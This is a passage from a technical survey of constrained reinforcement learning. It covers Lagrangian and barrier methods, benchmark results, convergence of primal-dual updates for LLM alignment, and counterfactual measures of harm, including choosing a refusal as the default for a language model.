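apart from a small constant in the denominator for numerical stability. The formula comes from the shortest change in the parameters that would bring the cost back to the threshold if cost were a straight-line function of them. The length of that change is $g/\|\nabla g\|$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of it that the correction aims for.

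With an excess of 0.08 and $\alpha = 0.5$, a shallow slope of 0.2 adds 1.0 to the multiplier, while a steep slope of 1 adds only 0.04. The correction is therefore large where cost responds weakly to the policy's parameters and small where a large correction would overshoot. It disappears once the policy meets the threshold, so it doesn't change the solutions of the constrained problem. However, it depends on an accurate cost gradient, which Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge is hard to obtain when costs are rare or change abruptly.

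A barrier penalty starts even before the policy reaches the threshold. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use

$$\varphi_\tau(g) = \begin{cases} -\frac{1}{\tau}\log(-g) & \text{if } g \le -\frac{1}{\tau^2} \\ \tau g - \frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{1}{\tau^2} + \frac{1}{\tau} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $g$ is the predicted cost minus the threshold. The slope of this function acts as the weight on cost. With a threshold of 0.10 and $\tau = 10$, the weight is 1 at zero cost, 2 at a cost of 0.05, and 10 from a cost of 0.09 upwards. An ordinary logarithmic barrier would become infinite at the threshold, so it couldn't handle a policy that starts out unsafe.

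Because the weight never reaches zero, even a policy well within the threshold loses some reward. In theory, the gap from the constrained optimum is at most $m/\tau$ plus a term for the method's bonus for exploring near the threshold. A larger $\tau$ reduces $m/\tau$ but makes the penalty steeper. The parameter $\tau$ must also be at least as large as the optimal multiplier, because the penalty beyond the threshold is linear with slope $\tau$. The method limits updates with a KL trust region instead of a clip.

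### Rewards and costs in tests

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the trust-region method of Achiam and colleagues. On AntCircle, where a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a circle, the cost limit was 50. P3O earned a reward of 254 at a cost of 46, and CPO earned 214 at a cost of 58. PPO-Lagrangian earned 190 at a cost of 28, leaving nearly half the allowance unused. On PointGather, where the limit was 0.5, P3O earned 4.57 at a cost of 0.51, PPO-Lagrangian 3.49 at 0.48, and CPO 3.11 at 0.73.

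Milosevic and colleagues ran a broader comparison on eight tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per method on each task. The table gives the final reward on four of these tasks, with the cost in brackets.

| Method | Ant | Hopper | PointGoal | RacecarCircle | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a constraint | 5,402 (887) | 1,810 (435) | 26.6 (50.7) | 40.8 (200) | 0 of 8 |
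| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,210 (28.9) | 240 (38.8) | 9.4 (22.5) | 30.9 (31.7) | 4 of 8 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 3,205 (26.2) | 1,657 (18.6) | 6.1 (21.8) | 8.1 (33.3) | 5 of 8 |
| CPO | 3,106 (25.1) | 1,696 (25.7) | 20.4 (28.2) | 29.8 (23.1) | 3 of 8 |
| P3O | 3,122 (21.2) | 1,633 (14.6) | 5.7 (17.1) | 0.9 (13.1) | 6 of 8 |
| C3PO | 3,043 (15.0) | 1,674 (9.9) | 23.8 (37.9) | 25.9 (5.0) | 6 of 8 |

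The results on RacecarCircle support approaching the threshold slowly. P3O stayed within the limit but learned almost nothing, while C3PO earned a reward of 25.9 at a lower cost than P3O. But on PointGoal, where C3PO's reward was high, its cost was about 50% over the limit, and on CarButton its cost was 53, more than twice the limit. CPO missed the limit on five tasks, though by less than one unit on two of them.

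Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO against 11 other methods on nine tasks, again with a limit of 25. CSPO met the limit on all nine. These are the results on five of them:

| Method | Ant | Hopper | CarGoal | PointButton | PointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,134 (24.3) | 607 (22.6) | 27.7 (26.8) | 9.1 (24.1) | 21.8 (22.0) |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 3,190 (25.3) | 1,579 (21.4) | 6.2 (24.6) | 1.4 (24.0) | 6.4 (25.1) |
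| CPO | 3,056 (19.6) | 1,639 (28.1) | 26.7 (27.4) | 7.0 (25.0) | 22.6 (26.9) |
| CSPO | 3,232 (24.5) | 1,692 (7.1) | 27.1 (24.0) | 10.2 (24.4) | 23.8 (23.7) |

CSPO did less well on HalfCheetah, where it scored 2,008, while the PID multiplier scored 2,798 within the limit. Its advantage over PPO-Lagrangian is small on most tasks, with Hopper the main exception.

On four walking and running tasks, Yang and colleagues' barrier method met every limit, while a Lagrangian version of TRPO exceeded three of the four. The barrier method also earned more reward on all four tasks, from 3% more on Hopper to 28% more on Walker. The limits were half the cost of an unconstrained policy, much looser than a limit of 25 on tasks where plain PPO incurs a cost of several hundred. Their main comparison did not include PPO-Lagrangian or CPO.

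Scores for the same baseline vary widely between papers. On PointGoal with a limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian scored 9.4 in tests by Milosevic and colleagues, 21.8 in tests by Belouadah and colleagues, and 22.8 in tests by Spoor and colleagues. Spoor's group trained for 35 million steps, compared with 10 million for Milosevic's. These differences are larger than most gaps between methods within a single paper, so a new method's lead over one set of baseline runs is weak evidence that the method is better.

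The number of settings a method has doesn't reliably show how hard it is to tune. P3O has one penalty weight, and Zhang and colleagues found that a wide range of values worked on their tasks, but P3O failed to learn RacecarCircle with their recommended settings. CSPO requires choosing $\alpha$ as well as the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. Belouadah and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, and also proposed setting it automatically from the size of the constraint violation. In their tests, CSPO was less sensitive to the multiplier's settings than other Lagrangian methods.

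Whether violations during training matter depends on the application. For a robot that learns in a real building, every collision matters, which favours methods that stay below the threshold from early on. Milosevic and colleagues contrast this with simulated training and language-model fine-tuning, where only the final policy has to meet the threshold.

### The average policy and the final one

The multiplier's update does guarantee something about cost, but only about the average over training. Each update raises $\lambda$ by at least $\eta_\lambda$ times the excess. Adding up $K$ updates from a starting value of 0 gives

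$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat J_{C,k} - d \ \le\ \frac{\lambda_K}{\eta_\lambda K}$$

where $\lambda_K$ is the multiplier after the last update. With $\lambda_K = 4$, $\eta_\lambda = 0.5$ and 1,000 updates, the average cost is at most 0.008 above the threshold. That holds even if the cost swings widely. If half the policies have a cost of 0.02 and half have 0.18, the average is exactly 0.10. If training happens to stop on a policy with a cost of 0.18, the final model exceeds the threshold by 80%.

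Developers could match the average by saving every policy and choosing one at random for each request, but that is impractical for large language models. Averaging the parameters doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting network doesn't behave like the average of the policies. A more practical option is to test several saved policies and deploy one that meets the threshold, after testing it again on new prompts in case the first result was luck.

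In some problems the final policy gets steadily worse. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a simple game. In its smallest version, one player chooses $x$ to increase the product $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to decrease it. The solution is $x = y = 0$, but each simultaneous gradient step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the players' distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they circle the solution about every 63 steps and double their distance from it about every 139. A policy and its multiplier can circle a solution in the same way, since the Lagrangian is also linear in $\lambda$.

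The remedy is an optimistic update, which uses recent gradients to predict the next one. For the multiplier, it replaces the current excess $e_t$ with $2e_t - e_{t-1}$. If the excess has just risen from 0.05 to 0.08, the update uses 0.11. The sum of these terms over training equals the accumulated excess plus the current excess, as long as the multiplier stays above zero. The optimistic multiplier is therefore a form of proportional-integral control with $K_P = K_I$.

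Li, Ju and Shroff proved that with optimistic updates to both the policy and the multiplier, the latest pair converges to the optimum. A bound on their combined distance from it shrinks by a constant factor with each iteration. The proof requires bounded rewards, a policy that satisfies every constraint by some margin, and a penalty on divergence from a reference model that gives every possible response at least some minimum probability. It also requires each update to be an exact optimisation over all possible policies, which is not possible with a neural network.

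A second result covers policies with adjustable parameters and approximate updates. It guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the update errors and on the minimum response probability, which can be below $10^{-300}$ for a response of 1,000 tokens, so the guarantee may be very loose. The optimum often lies on the threshold, so a policy close to the optimum can still slightly exceed the threshold. The theorem also takes the learned cost scores as given, so it doesn't correct for a biased scorer.

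The experiment also departs from the theory in that Li, Ju and Shroff trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with ordinary clipped PPO and applied the optimistic correction only to the logarithm of the multiplier. They deliberately chose large step sizes that made the standard method unstable. The optimistic version satisfied the safety constraint and scored higher than the standard method on both helpfulness and safety, as judged by the same reward and cost models used in training. This shows that the correction works with large step sizes, but they did not test moderate ones, so it is unclear whether it improves a well-tuned run.

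## Harm measured against what would otherwise have happened

The rules for setting $\lambda$ take the cost signal as given. An ordinary cost depends only on what happened, so an agent is penalized for damage it could not have prevented. Suppose 12% of a hospital's patients will die whatever treatment a system recommends. If each death has a cost of 1 and the limit on average cost per patient is 0.10, no policy can meet the limit and a Lagrange multiplier will keep rising.

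An ordinary cost can also hide what caused the damage. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The expected cost is the same because 20% of patients die with each treatment. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, while treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered on their own. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

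### Holding chance events fixed

To count only the deaths that a treatment caused, one has to know what would have happened to the same patient without it. A structural causal model makes this comparison possible by writing the outcome as a fixed function of three things:

$$Y = f(a, x, e)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $x$ is the known circumstances and $e$ is everything else that affects the outcome, such as an undetected allergy. Together they determine the outcome, so changing $a$ while keeping $x$ and $e$ the same gives the counterfactual outcome.

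In the model for the two treatments, patients have three independent traits. Half would recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only in resistant patients who would not have recovered anyway, so it harms nobody. Treatment 2 kills the allergic 20%, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10% of patients.

### Harm, benefit and the harm-averse objective

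Richens and colleagues compare the actual outcome $y$ with the outcome $Y_{\bar a}$ that a default action $\bar a$ would have produced:

$$h(a,x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ U(\bar a, x, Y_{\bar a}) - U(a,x,y)\big)\ \big|\ a,x,y\big]$$

The utility $U$ measures how well off the affected person is. The average covers all chance events consistent with what happened. The maximum floors each difference at zero, so one person's gain can't cancel another's loss. This floor is unrelated to clipping a probability ratio.

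Benefit $b$ is the same quantity with the two utilities swapped. The difference between expected benefit and expected harm is the average effect of the action:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \bar a] = \mathbb{E}[b \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid a]$$

An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. The harm-averse objective is instead

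$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[h \mid a]$$

With this objective, the agent needs $1+\lambda$ units of benefit to justify each unit of harm.

Suppose the default always yields 5, and a gamble yields 9 or 3 with equal chance. The gamble gains 4 half the time and loses 2 half the time, so its expected benefit is 2 and its expected harm is 1. A harm-averse agent takes it only if $6 - \lambda$ is greater than 5, which means $\lambda$ below 1. Other measures of the same gamble give different numbers:

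| Measure | Point of comparison | Value for the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | The default's average outcome | +1 |
| Expected harm | The default's outcome under the same chance events, counting only losses | 1 |
| Harm rate | The same, counting how often a loss occurs | 1/2 |
| Advantage | The average of a policy that gambles half the time | +0.5 |
| Cost of 1 for any outcome below 4 | A fixed standard | 1/2 |

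If the default always yielded 3, the expected cost would still be 1/2 but the harm would be zero. If the policy always gambled, the advantage would fall to zero but the expected harm would still be 1.

Harm aversion also differs from risk aversion. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested \$80 and can expect a return of \$100, with a standard deviation of \$100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a certain \$10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give back \$80. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the free \$10. It scales the investment if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is large, because the penalty also covers market variance that the assistant didn't cause. A harm-averse assistant never cancels, and it takes the \$10 if the weight on harm, $\lambda$, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies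 the investment by 20, which could turn a loss of \$100 into one of \$2,000.

### When conditions change

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, so treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. They proved that an agent maximising the harm-averse objective never chooses a strictly harmful action, for any positive $\lambda$ and in any environment. They also proved that any objective based only on actions, circumstances and actual outcomes can favour a strictly harmful action after some change in conditions, even if the agent retrains. This second proof requires the default and at least two other actions to have overlapping ranges of utility.

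The reason is that harm depends on how chance events pair the outcomes of different actions. Suppose the default now yields 7 or 3 with equal chance, and the gamble still yields 9 or 3. The average effect is +1 in every row of this table:

| Pairing of outcomes | Expected harm | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both are high or both are low | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 1 | 1/4 |
| One is high when the other is low | 2 | 1/2 |

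Suppose an agent must choose between two gambles, A and B, that each yield 9 or 3. In one environment, A's outcome is higher when the default's is higher, and B's is higher when the default's is lower. In a second environment, A and B swap roles. Each gamble has the same distribution of outcomes in both environments, so an objective that uses only actual outcomes ranks A and B the same way in both. It must therefore either favour the more harmful gamble in one environment or rank the two gambles equally in both.

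The theorem shows that such a change in conditions exists, but not that it is likely. The proposed remedy is also hard to apply, because an agent that learns only from outcome data can't calculate the right harm penalty. The data look the same in both environments, so the agent needs a correct causal model from another source.

Richens and colleagues tested the harm-averse objective on doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a statistical model from a meta-analysis of randomised trials. Utility was the improvement in symptoms, and the default was a dose of zero. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With $\lambda = 100$, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Giving up 2% of the average effect reduced expected harm by 90%.

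However, the expected harm was very small to begin with. The formula and parameters put it at about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points. The measure also leaves out side effects.

In the same model, a variance penalty initially favoured lower, less harmful doses. When they added a source of variation that was largest in untreated patients and shrank as the dose rose, the penalty instead selected a dose that was both less effective and more harmful than the one with the largest average effect.

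### Choosing the default

The amount of harm depends heavily on the default. In the treatment example, a doctor with no duty to treat might use "no treatment" as the default, while clinical guidelines might make treatment 1 the default. The causal model gives these shares of patients harmed:

| Action taken | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 30% |
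| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% |

An agent that copies the default causes no harm by this measure, so some policy can always meet a limit on expected harm. The hospital system would no longer face an impossible constraint. But the measure also doesn't penalize an agent for repeating harm that the default already causes. If the default policy for a language model gives detailed answers to dangerous requests, a model that gives the same answers has a harm score of zero.

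Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility $d$ in place of a default action, where $d$ represents how well off the person should expect to be. An action harms someone if the outcome's utility is below $d$ and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. Their test for causation can change the action while holding other events fixed as they actually happened.

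In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues measure the amount of harm as

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(d,\ U(o')) - U(o)\big)$$

where $o$ is the actual outcome and $o'$ is the outcome in the comparison. They take the largest value over all the alternatives. With $d = 5$, the gamble against a certain 5 has an expected harm of 1, as before. With $d = 9$, refusing the gamble has an expected harm of 2, because half the time the agent passes up a gain of 4. The cautious choice then counts as twice as harmful as the gamble.

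Beckers and colleagues find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. The 16% matches the share of patients who die after treatment 1 but would have been cured by treatment 2. The 20% matches the share whom treatment 2 kills, including those who would have died of the disease anyway. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues compare each treatment only with no treatment, not with the other treatment. Richens and colleagues reply that in medicine, a treatment that works less well than another is normally called less beneficial, not harmful.

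### Hard cases

Both accounts can distinguish harming someone from failing to help. Suppose Alice could give Bob a set of golf clubs but decides not to. If the default action is to give nothing, or the default utility is Bob's utility without the clubs, Alice does no harm. If Alice works in a shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default becomes Bob having them, so withholding them is harmful under either account.

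Harm is harder to measure when another cause would have done it anyway. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs moments before Eve would have. Bob would have lost them either way, so the basic definition of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm. They offer a second version that follows only some of the causal paths. It holds Eve's actual behaviour fixed, so she steals nothing, and then removes Alice's theft. Bob then keeps the clubs, so the theft counts as harm. The causal test of Beckers and colleagues also counts it as harm, without a separate definition.

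Beckers and colleagues object that this choice of paths gives the modeller too much freedom. For example, Richens and colleagues discuss two cases with the same causal model. In one, a thief takes \$1 from Bob and so prevents another thief from taking \$2. In the other, Alice shoots a captive who would otherwise die under torture. To count only the theft as harm, Richens and colleagues block a causal path in the first case and include every path in the second. The modeller therefore has to make a moral judgement before calculating the harm.

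The rival definition also has counterexamples. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who sees a soldier drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The officer could not have saved the soldier, but the definition still counts staying on the bank as harm because it allows a comparison in which the officer attempts a rescue and the first sharpshooter doesn't shoot.

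A default action is easier to use in training because it requires only one comparison per decision. The definition by Beckers and colleagues requires searching over alternative actions and over sets of events to hold fixed, and this search quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Neither account provides a general rule for choosing the default.

### Why data alone cannot measure harm

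No patient record contains both the outcome of taking a drug and the outcome of not taking it at the same moment. A randomised trial shows the distribution of outcomes under each action, but not how the outcomes pair up in individual patients.

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, proved how general this problem is. They considered losses that depend on the outcomes of all possible actions. If the recorded actions were as good as random given the known circumstances, data determine the expected loss only when the loss is a sum of terms that each involve one potential outcome. Counterfactual harm usually fails this condition because the maximum links two outcomes. It satisfies the condition when the default always yields 5, since harm is then $\max(0, 5 - Y)$, which depends only on the gamble's result.

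Koch and Imai showed that when there are only two actions, each loss of this additive form ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary loss based on the actual outcome. A developer who wants a penalty that distinguishes killing a patient from failing to save one therefore needs an assumption about how a patient's outcomes under the two actions are related.

Without such an assumption, data can still put bounds on harm. In the treatment example, half of untreated patients survive and 20% of treated patients die. The share harmed can't exceed 20%, but it could be zero. Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the upper bound when the causal model is unknown, which ensures at least the intended degree of harm aversion. However, the upper bound is 20% for both treatments, so both receive the same penalty.

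A plausible assumption about behaviour can sometimes replace a full causal model. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study software that gives an expert a shortlist of answers and requires the expert to choose from it. The software causes harm if the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the shortlist. They assume that removing wrong options never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Harm then occurs exactly when the expert would have been right alone and the shortlist omits the correct answer, so records of experts working alone are enough to measure it.

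Nobody can test this assumption, because it compares two answers from the same expert under identical conditions. Straitouri and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, that removing wrong options does not reduce the probability of a correct answer. Experiments can test this weaker assumption, but it gives only a range for the amount of harm.

### A harm penalty in reinforcement learning

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) begins with an example in which four patients each receive surgery or medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the eight decisions are harmful, meaning that the patient would have done better with the other treatment. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to 1/4. The switch loses one point and avoids two harmful decisions, so it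 is better overall if each harmful decision is penalised by more than half a point.

Their objective replaces the outcome at each step with

$$Y_t(a) - \lambda \Pr\big(Y_t(a) < Y_t(a') \mid X_t\big)$$

where $X_t$ is the patient's state and $a'$ is a reference action. The penalty depends on how often the action causes a loss, not on how large the loss is. If the gamble against a certain 5 yielded 4.9 instead of 3 in the bad case, its harm rate would still be 1/2, but its expected harm would fall from 1 to 0.05. Li and colleagues also provide a version that penalises the size of the loss.

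Each comparison covers only the immediate outcome, so an action that helps now but leaves the patient worse off later incurs no harm penalty at that step. The version that Richens and colleagues outline for sequential decisions has the same limitation.

To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues assume a copula, a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. For normally distributed outcomes, their choice gives

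$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{a'} - \mu_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2q\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each action's outcome in the current state. The remaining quantity, $q$, is the correlation between the outcomes that a patient would have under the two actions. Data can't determine it.

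Suppose the mean outcome of action $a$ is 1 point higher than that of $a'$, and both outcomes have a standard deviation of 2. The harm rate is 36% if $q = 0$, 31% if $q = 0.5$, and zero if $q = 1$. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing a range of values. Their theorems on the performance and harm of the learned policy assume that the estimated harm rate is close to the true one, so they don't remove the problem.

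They subtract the penalty from each recorded outcome, then train with fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a function to stored data to predict the long-run value of each action. The final policy chooses the action with the highest predicted value. Fitted Q-iteration is not a form of PPO and has no probability ratio to clip.

The method was tested on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. The ranges in the table cover correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

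| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6.06 | 0.268 |
| $\lambda = 3$ | 5.32–5.70 | 0.122–0.130 |
| $\lambda = 5$ | 5.09–5.25 | 0.081–0.113 |
| $\lambda = 7$ | 4.90–5.10 | 0.065–0.077 |
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 0.383 |

With $\lambda = 3$, the harm rate fell by about half and the outcome by 6–12%. With $\lambda = 7$, the harm rate fell by 71–76% and the outcome by 16–19%. A loss of up to 19% is substantial, although Li and colleagues conclude that the method does not compromise effectiveness.

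The harm rates are also less certain than the outcomes because they come from the same formula as the penalty. If the assumed correlation is wrong, the same error affects both training and evaluation. The check on different correlations is hard to interpret because the reported harm rate for the policy without a penalty is 0.268 at all three values, although the formula would normally give three different rates.

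Simulations avoid this problem because both outcomes are available. In a simulation with linear equations, a penalty weight of 0.1 reduced average harm from 0.126 to 0.070 and the outcome only from 2.30 to 2.26. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.9 left average harm at 0.043 but lowered the outcome from 1.71 to 0.98, below the 1.55 achieved by choosing at random.

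## Counterfactual harm inside a clipped update

Li and colleagues subtracted their harm penalty from stored outcomes and trained without clipping. In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) put counterfactual harm into PPO itself. They trained simulated vehicles and penalised only the collisions that a vehicle's own driving caused or made worse.

### Collisions that no policy can prevent

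A rover that starts close to a wall, at speed and on a slippery surface, will hit the wall whatever it does. If many episodes begin like this, no policy can satisfy an ordinary constraint against collisions. Suppose the unavoidable collisions keep the average violation at least 0.2 above the limit, and the multiplier's learning rate is 0.5. The multiplier rises by at least 0.1 after every batch and reaches at least 1,500 after 15,000 batches. At that weight, the reward has little effect on the update, and small errors in the estimated cost can dominate it.

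Developers often avoid the problem by starting every episode somewhere safe, for example with the rover standing still in the middle of its corridor. Vaskov and colleagues object that the rover then rarely visits states from which it can only just recover, and may drive unsafely when it reaches one. In some environments, outside forces also push the vehicle into hopeless states wherever it starts.

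Another option is to set the limit to the average violation of a default policy, such as braking. The limit can always be met because the default policy meets it. But the average covers all starting positions, so the trained policy may crash where braking would have prevented a crash, as long as it avoids enough crashes elsewhere. Vaskov and colleagues therefore compare the two policies at every state the vehicle visits.

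### One update, step by step

Each cycle begins as in ordinary PPO. The current policy drives thousands of simulated vehicles for 24 time steps, and the program records states, actions and rewards. A constraint function $g(s)$ is positive when the vehicle breaks the safety rule, and larger values mean worse violations. For the rover, $g(s)$ is the distance past the corridor's edge or into an obstacle.

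The program then returns to each visited state and replays the next few steps with the default policy in control. This policy brakes the rover as hard as possible and steers it towards the centre of the corridor. The replay uses the same friction and random disturbances as the original drive, so only the policy differs.

If $v_\pi$ is the worst violation that follows under the trained policy and $v_\mu$ is the worst under the default, the harm at that state is

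$$H = \max\big(0,\ v_\pi - \max(0,\ v_\mu)\big)$$

These examples give distances in metres past the edge, with negative numbers for a vehicle that stays clear of it:

| Trained policy's worst position | Default's worst position | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −0.8 | 0 |

The last row results from the inner maximum. Without that maximum, the rover would receive a penalty of 0.7 for passing closer to the wall than a braking rover would, even though neither rover touches the wall.

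The comparison has to cover several future steps. A rover heading for a wall may be able to stop from ten metres away but not from two. At two metres it would also crash under the default, so the harm there is small or zero. The penalty applies at the earlier state, where braking would still have worked. The medical method of Li and colleagues compares only immediate outcomes, so it would miss this harm.

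Replaying every episode to its end would be slow, so each replay lasts five steps for the rover. A learned value function $V$ predicts the default's worst violation after that. Working backwards through the replay, the program estimates the worst violation from each state as

$$\hat v_t = \max\Big(g(s_t),\ \gamma\big(\nu\,\hat v_{t+1} + (1-\nu)\,V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big)$$

It takes a maximum instead of a sum because the constraint concerns the worst moment. A higher $\nu$ gives more weight to the replay with the actual chance events and less to the value function, which predicts what usually happens.

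Another value function, $V_H$, predicts the largest harm still to come under the trained policy. The harm advantage $A^H_t$ is the estimated harm minus this prediction. PPO then optimises

$$\rho_t\,\big(A^R_t - \lambda A^H_t\big)$$

plus a small bonus for keeping the policy random. The published loss omits the clip for brevity, but one ratio multiplies the combined advantage, which corresponds to combining the advantages before a single clip. The clip therefore also limits how quickly one batch can suppress a harmful manoeuvre.

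The constraint requires expected harm to be zero. A policy that copies the default meets it from any starting state, so unavoidable collisions no longer drive the multiplier up. But because harm is never negative and the limit is zero, the standard update raises the multiplier whenever measured harm is positive and never lowers it.

### Why the replay keeps the same noise

Vaskov and colleagues also tested a comparison that takes less computation because it uses the default's average outcome from each state instead of a replay. Suppose a corridor is equally likely to be slippery near its start or near its end. The trained policy violates the wall constraint by 0.4 metres in one case, and the default violates it by 0.4 metres in the other. Their average violations are equal, so comparing averages shows no difference. With the replay, the measured harm is 0.4 metres half the time, or 0.2 metres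 on average.

Both comparisons come in two versions. One penalises the size of the harm. The other penalises how often harm occurs, however small it is.

### Results for the rover and the trailer

The rover had to drive through a U-shaped corridor and stop at a goal, on a surface whose friction varied between episodes. In the other task, a tractor had to park a trailer whose wheelbase it couldn't observe. The violation measure in the tractor task increased with speed, so a fast collision counted as worse than a slow one. The default action was to brake fully without turning the wheel.

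Vaskov and colleagues tested each trained policy from 20,000 random starts. Braking could not prevent a violation in about half of the rover's starts and 22% of the trailer's. The table gives the probability of causing harm and the probability of reaching the goal safely from a start where the default would have been safe. The first two rows show methods from earlier work, and "safe starts" means training began only from states chosen to be safe.

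| Constraint | Rover: harm | Rover: success | Trailer: harm | Trailer: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct behaviour specification, safe starts | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Instantaneous constraint, safe starts | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Worst violation, safe starts | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Chance of violation, safe starts | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Worst violation, limit from default's average | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
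| Chance of violation, limit from default's average | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| Average comparison at each state, size | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Average comparison at each state, frequency | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Counterfactual harm, size | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Counterfactual harm, frequency | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.93 |

The best harm constraint reduced the probability of harm to 0.02 for the rover, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 for the six constraints without a comparison at each state. For the trailer, the probability was 0.11, compared with 0.16 to 0.23. Success rates did not fall, at 0.99 for the rover and 0.93 for the trailer.

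However, a different version did best on each task, and the other version did no better than the best ordinary constraint. Penalising the size of harm gave 0.05 for the rover, and penalising its frequency gave 0.17 for the trailer. Vaskov and colleagues attribute the trailer result to the speed term. When a collision is unavoidable, only full braking causes no extra harm, and a policy that samples its actions from a bell curve rarely brakes at exactly the maximum. The frequency version counts even slightly weaker braking as a complete failure. The rover avoids this problem because a range of steering actions can prevent harm.

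The harm column also favours methods that trained on harm. Their lead is smaller on the other measures. For the trailer, the best harm constraint was safe in 94% of the starts where braking would have been safe, the same share as the best ordinary constraint, though the ordinary constraint led to more severe collisions. Testing from 20,000 starts leaves a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points, but the table has one figure per method, so it does not show how much the results vary between training runs.

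The replays and extra value functions lengthened training by 5% for the rover and 25% for the trailer. These increases are small because both simulators are fast and the replays cover only four or five steps.

Several conditions made the experiments easier than most applications. Vaskov and colleagues had the simulator, could observe every random disturbance and designed the default policies by hand. Each environment contained only one trained vehicle. They used the same hyperparameters for all methods and, if performance worsened late in training, selected the checkpoint with the fewest violations, breaking ties by success rate.

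### Choosing a default for a language model

A language model meets some of these conditions. A default model can answer the same prompt, so a replay is possible. But developers have no simulator for what the user does with the answer, so a cost model has to score the text instead. Replaying from every position in a 1,000-token response would also require the default model to generate about 500,000 extra tokens. Generating one default reply per prompt takes much less compute. The penalty is then the cost model's score for the trained model's response minus its score for the default reply, floored at zero.

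The simplest default is a refusal. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a judge that rates the harm of a response from 1 to 5 and is instructed to give every refusal a 1. If a refusal has zero cost, the counterfactual penalty equals the ordinary cost, so developers who score responses this way already use a refusal as the default.

Research on side effects has a similar convention. Its baseline is often what would have happened if the agent had taken no action, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). Kosoy's related proposal uses as its baseline the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human.

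In a conversation, "no action" can mean refusing from the start or refusing only at the current turn. Suppose an assistant reveals a dangerous detail in its first reply and then answers two harmless follow-up questions. Under the first baseline, the penalty can apply to all three replies, because the user still has the detail. Under the second, it applies only to the first reply. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the second baseline for its agents, so that one action does not incur repeated penalties and inaction never incurs any.

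A refusal can do harm, however. Someone who describes the symptoms of an overdose may be worse off after a refusal than after an ordinary answer. If refusal is the default, it still has a harm score of zero.

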